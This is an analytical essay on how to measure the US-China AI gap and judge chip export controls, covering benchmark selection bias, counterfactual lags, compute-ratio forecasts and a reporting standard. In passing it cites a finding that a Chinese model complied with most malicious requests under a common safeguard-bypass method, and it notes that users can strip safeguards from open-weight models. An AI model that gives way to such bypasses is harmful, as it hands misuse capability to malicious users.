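Nvidia had a direct interest in looser rules on chip sales to China. Tuquero reported that in January 2026 the US government allowed it to sell its second most powerful AI chips there, with restrictions. But a small gap can also hurt Nvidia if it suggests that good models need fewer chips. On the day Kimi K3 was released, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 2% and Google's fell by 4.4%.

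On the Chinese side, Moonshot AI told investors after Kimi K3's success that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, so it stood to benefit from the impression of near-parity. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The article discloses that Alibaba, whose new model was part of the evidence, owns the newspaper. Alibaba is also an investor in Moonshot AI.

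CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads. In a 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI described itself as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". That gives it a reason to emphasize weaknesses in Chinese models, though it also found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on most tests.

An interest in the result is a reason to check a measurement, but it doesn't show that the measurement is wrong. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark, and Artificial Analysis broadly confirmed Moonshot AI's results, even though both Chinese companies had an interest in high scores. Mozilla promotes open-source software and would benefit if open models did well. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla put the open models' lag at four months, the same as Epoch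 AI's average for early 2026. The agreement would be weaker evidence if Mozilla relied on Epoch AI's data.

Interests have more influence over which true results people publish. The Decoder counted about seven first places for Kimi K3 among the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI reported. Someone could cite those seven to argue that China had taken the lead, or the other 28 to argue the opposite, and the scores would be accurate either way. Readers need the omitted results to detect this selection.

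Choosing benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did, prevents an evaluator from dropping a test after seeing the scores, but the evaluator can still decide not to publish results on an entire topic. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content.

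## Which measure each policy argument needs

The arguments for and against export controls on AI chips depend on different quantities, which are often not the ones that their advocates quote.

| Conclusion | Quantity it depends on |
|---|---|
| The controls have failed, or have worked | The actual gap compared with the gap there would have been without controls |
| A lead buys time for safety work | The forward-looking lag, counted from the leader's best internal model |
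| Controls deny China dangerous capabilities | The date on which a Chinese model crosses a named threshold |
| Controls protect economic leadership | Revenue or share of use |
| Controls protect military advantage | Results in contests, and the number of copies each side can run |

### Whether the controls have worked

The argument that the controls failed has two premises: Washington introduced them to keep China well behind, and the gap has since shrunk. According to Chow, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead when the first controls took effect in October 2022. By July 2026 the lead was down to months or even weeks. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*, a 2026 newsletter article, concluded that, on the face of it, the controls had not created a significant gap between frontier models.

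Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also called the controls "a failure" in May 2025, but the evidence Axios (2025) reported was about chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and China's own chip industry was surging.

The opposite argument is that the remaining gap proves the controls have worked. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) called them "incredibly successful". Anthropic said American models were still at least several months ahead, and that Chinese developers had stayed that close only through talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation.

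Both arguments lack an estimate of what the lead would have been without the policy. The policy's effect is the difference between that lead and the actual one, and a trend shows only the actual one. For example, if the American lead fell from three years in 2022 to five months today, that decline would be compatible with all three rows of the next table.

| Lag today without controls | Actual lag today | Effect of the controls |
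|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 5 months | Added 5 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | None |
| 8 months | 5 months | Removed 3 months |

The last row would apply if the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find better algorithms they would otherwise have missed. Anthropic considered this possibility and argued that such algorithms had not made up for the chip shortage, partly because finding them also takes computation.

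The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, argued that the controls were designed to slow and shrink China's progress, not to end it. If that was the aim, the controls could have worked even if the gap is shrinking. But a remaining gap doesn't show that they worked, since China might have been just as far behind without them.

Chinese executives have often named the shortage of chips as their main constraint. That is good evidence that more chips would help them, but it doesn't show how many months the gap would shrink by. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, went further and claimed that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Testing that claim would require estimating how the gap would change with more chips, then doing the same for each other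 factor, such as distillation.

On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese developers through data centers in other countries. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited a CNBC report that tighter access to chips and new limits on distillation could together widen the gap through 2027. If the gap widens, the trend won't show which of the two restrictions was responsible.

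### Estimating the gap without controls

Analysts have to model the gap that would exist under a different policy, because nobody can observe it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, compares two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies can rent computing power from American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States cuts off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

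Rhodium Group estimated the ratio of computing capacity installed in the United States to all the capacity available to Chinese companies. The stricter policy would raise the ratio in 2027 from 6 to 12. The ratio in 2030 also depends on how quickly China expands its own chip production.

| Policy | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows strongly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|
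| Looser controls | 3 | 5 |
| Stricter controls | 5 | 17 |

These ratios measure computing capacity, not capability. We can roughly estimate the lag by assuming that training compute has the same ratio and that the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Ratios of 3, 5 and 17 then correspond to lags of 5.0, 7.3 and 12.9 months. The stricter policy would add about two months if Chinese production grows strongly and five to six months if it grows weakly. Faster progress or successful distillation would shrink both figures.

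That calculation assumes that American policy doesn't affect Chinese chip production. Huang and others have argued that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. If they are right, the realistic choice is between looser controls with weak Chinese production and tighter controls with strong Chinese production. The ratio is 5 in both cases, so tighter controls would gain nothing by 2030.

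Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* disagrees, arguing that Chinese companies will buy every Chinese chip they can get and add American ones, so American sales wouldn't slow China's own chip industry. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* also rejects the view that the controls backfired by accelerating Chinese chipmaking.

The record supports parts of both positions. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025, according to Eye on China, but both this rise and Beijing's main programs to support its chip industry began before the controls. In January 2026, when the United States was willing to sell H200s, Beijing told its agents to block the imports, and by late April Nvidia had sold none to China. This suggests that China would pursue self-reliance even if it could buy American chips. But Beijing may have learned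 from the earlier controls not to depend on them. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) reported expert opinion that tighter restrictions reduce China's access to chips in the short term and strengthen Beijing's incentive to make its own.

The effect of export controls on China's chips is easier to establish than their effect on its models. The Council on Foreign Relations report *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. It attributes Huawei's difficulties partly to controls on chipmaking equipment, which have left its manufacturer with older technology. This is evidence that the controls limit China's chips, but whether they also limit its models depends on how much developers can compensate with better algorithms,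 distillation and foreign chips.

### A lead as time for safety work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to slow down so that safety research can catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In the same essay, he asked Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported the Chinese government's hostile reply.

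The two requests share the premise, summarized in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If so, a longer lead allows more time for safety.

The lead in this argument is a forward-looking lag, meaning the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Suppose this is ten months. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in ten months. If the two normally advance at the same speed and the leader slows to half its pace, the follower catches up in 20 months, during which the leader makes ten months' worth of normal progress. In both cases, the leader gains ten months beyond the time its progress would normally take.

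The count should start from the leader's best internal model, because the developer would be delaying that model's successor. By scaling01's forecast, China will match Claude Mythos Preview a little over 12 months after Anthropic's staff first had access to it, minus any time the Chinese developer takes to release its own model.

On that estimate, the American lead could allow about one extra year, the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for. A backward-looking lag of five months would suggest that it could allow much less. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities, which matches Amodei's range.

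A lead is unnecessary if both countries slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for coordinating with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls. China might also slow down without an agreement if its developers depend on distilling American models.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) argued that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. A country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and experiments, so if it slows down, it might later speed up again faster than its rival. In that case, the compute ratio is a better guide than the present lag to how much the United States can safely slow down. Parrack also discusses the danger that China might pool its computing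 power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate.

Anthropic also argues that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and governments to avoid regulation. For this argument, the perceived lead matters more than the actual one. A misleading headline about parity could create that pressure even if the forward-looking lag were a year.

### Denying dangerous capabilities

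Anthropic's main example of a dangerous capability is Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks on its own. If a Chinese developer had built a model of that level first, the Chinese government would have been the first to have that capability. Anthropic argues that China lacks the chips to build such models first, so controls keep it from getting such capabilities.

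Testing this requires naming the capability and recording when each side reaches it. If the threshold is building complete attacks without help, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 reached it about four months after Mythos Preview launched, or more than five months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. A stricter threshold could give a later date.

"Delay" is therefore a more accurate word than "deny" in this case. To know how much of the delay the controls caused, we would also need to know when China would have crossed the threshold without them.

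The date also depends on whether the policy is meant to stop the Chinese state or criminals, because criminals usually have to wait until someone releases a model. Safeguards matter little for open-weight models because users can remove them. They can also be weak to begin with. Anthropic cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If Chinese developers keep more of their best models closed, as Anthropic thinks they are starting to do, the date for criminals will fall further behind the date for the state.

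### Economic leadership and military advantage

David Feith argues in a text published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that controls preserve America's economic lead. He calls computing power "the lifeblood of the AI economy" and says that China has less of it and that controls keep it that way. He supports this premise with figures for chip production, but his conclusion is about the economy, so revenue or share of use would test it better.

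Chips affect revenue directly, as Moonshot AI found when it ran short of computing capacity after releasing Kimi K3. Chip controls could therefore protect American companies' revenue even if Chinese models were equally good.

But the same policy can help one industry and hurt another. Huang's figures describe a loss for an American chip seller, while Anthropic could gain customers if its Chinese rivals lack chips. Anyone who claims that controls protect or damage American economic leadership has to say whether they mean chips, models or the businesses that use them. Anthropic treats adoption at home and distribution abroad as separate fronts, and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by doing better on both. China already leads in share of use among open models.

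The military argument is that AI strengthens armed forces, and that controls keep the best AI from China's military. FDD describes the policy's purpose as keeping American AI from the Chinese military. Amodei warned that a Chinese lead could allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agreed that the United States must keep up but asked, "Lead on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long?" A benchmark lead matters in war only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter.

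The best evidence would be results from contests between the two sides' systems, such as drone duels or attacks on defended networks, but armies rarely publish these. The number of copies each side can run is easier to estimate, because chip figures don't have to be converted into capability. If stricter controls doubled the compute ratio from 6 to 12, the United States could run 12 copies of a similar model for every Chinese copy instead of 6, assuming that both countries gave the same share of their chips to military work.

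A lead in models also has to last long enough to put them into service. Anthropic claims that a government can field a new AI capability in weeks, in which case even a five-month lead is valuable. Steckler expects slower adoption, at least for physical systems such as drones.

### Choosing the measure by what people value

Fogelson and colleagues propose choosing a measure based on how people value improvements in capability in practice. They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the code every few hours and wants as few errors as possible in each batch, so cheap models will eventually do as well as expensive ones. The other wants to hand over longer and longer tasks and will keep benefiting from a better model.

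Chess shows the same difference. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a supercomputer has no useful advantage over the phone against human players, but it may still beat the phone. A country that wants to defeat a fixed defense is like the supercomputer playing humans, and one whose opponent also keeps improving is like the supercomputer playing the phone.

The choice of measure can also change whether a danger seems to be growing. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases and its successor in 0.5%, but the successor is more capable and each of its failures does ten times as much damage. The failure rate has halved, while the expected harm per case has risen fivefold.

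Fogelson and colleagues apply this to export controls. If the relevant measure is bounded, controls only delay the restricted country, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving. If the measure is unbounded and grows fast enough with computing power, controls can sustain a gap indefinitely.

This helps explain why some analysts support controls but expect little from them in the long run. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argued that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership, and that the United States should combine them with investment in innovation. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argued that controls on chips and hardware alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. The theorem predicts this on a bounded measure, but on an unbounded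 one the argument needs another premise, such as that China will eventually make enough chips of its own.

A delay can still be useful, because convergence can take longer than the period most governments plan for. Even a delay of a few months may be useful if defenders spend it repairing their software.

### Objections to a measure based on value

Nobody knows the value function, so nobody can say what a model ten points above today's best would be worth to an economy or how many battles it would win. The theorem requires only the function's general shape, but even that can be impossible to observe. If value levels off only far above the present frontier, today's data look the same as if it never levels off. Such a distant ceiling doesn't matter for a decision about the next five years, which depends on how quickly value rises over the range that models will cover in that time.

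This is manageable when the purpose is narrow. A company that wants to know when criminals will be able to break into its network can describe the threshold and test for it. "Economic leadership" covers so many kinds of work that no single function will fit, but an analyst can try several plausible ones and see whether the policy conclusion changes. From December 2025 to July 2026, for example, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank in points on Epoch AI's index but grew on the doubling scale. An analyst who relies on that trend has to justify the choice of scale.

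The second objection is that choosing a value function reopens the policy dispute. Someone who fears China's military will treat the value of AI as unlimited, while someone who wants to sell chips may say that cheap models are already good enough for most purposes. Each will find a measure that supports the policy they already favored. Fogelson and colleagues accept part of this, calling the choice of a measure a "substantive decision" that implies a view of how AI capabilities matter.

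Their method can make parts of such a dispute testable, though it can't settle the dispute. For example, two people who disagree about whether a better model would win more drone duels can run trials, whereas they may have nothing to investigate if they only disagree about whether "the gap" is growing.

They can also agree on statements that hold under many measures. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored higher than Kimi K3 on the Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis indexes and on two tests of office work. Kimi K3 won on some individual benchmarks, but one can accept that the American model was ahead overall without deciding what a point is worth.

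The direction of a trend can also be the same whichever measure is used. Between January and May 2025, the American lead over DeepSeek in METR's tests grew in minutes, as a ratio and in months, though the margins of error were wide. This agreement doesn't show what caused the change, so it can't show whether the controls worked.

### A reporting standard

A claim about an AI lead can be checked if it states the models, the dates, the scale, the kind of distance, the uncertainty and the purpose of the comparison. The South China Morning Post's headline from July 22, 2026, "As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?", includes almost none of these. In the article, Chow supplies some, and the table shows how Epoch AI's data from September could fill in the rest.

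| Item | Headline and article | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Models | New models from Moonshot AI and Alibaba | The best public Chinese model at each date, compared with earlier American ones |
| Dates | From late 2022 to July 2026 | December 1, 2025 and July 16, 2026 |
| Scale | None | Epoch AI's capability index |
| Distance | Lead down "from months to weeks" | Backward-looking lag down from almost eight months to about five |
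| Uncertainty | "Seemingly" | July lag of roughly three to eight months |
| Purpose | Pressure on American AI policy | Comparison of the general ability of public models |

A headline based on the last column could read, "China's best public AI model trails by about five months, down from eight, on a general index." A sentence below it would add that the July figure could be anywhere from three to eight months, so the lag may not have shrunk, and that the figure doesn't measure the effect of export controls.

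Ahmed's November headline warning that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months would need the same details. Because it is a forecast, it should also include a target date and the export controls assumed. Chow's "weeks" would be accurate in a headline that named Artificial Analysis' index, on which Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind.
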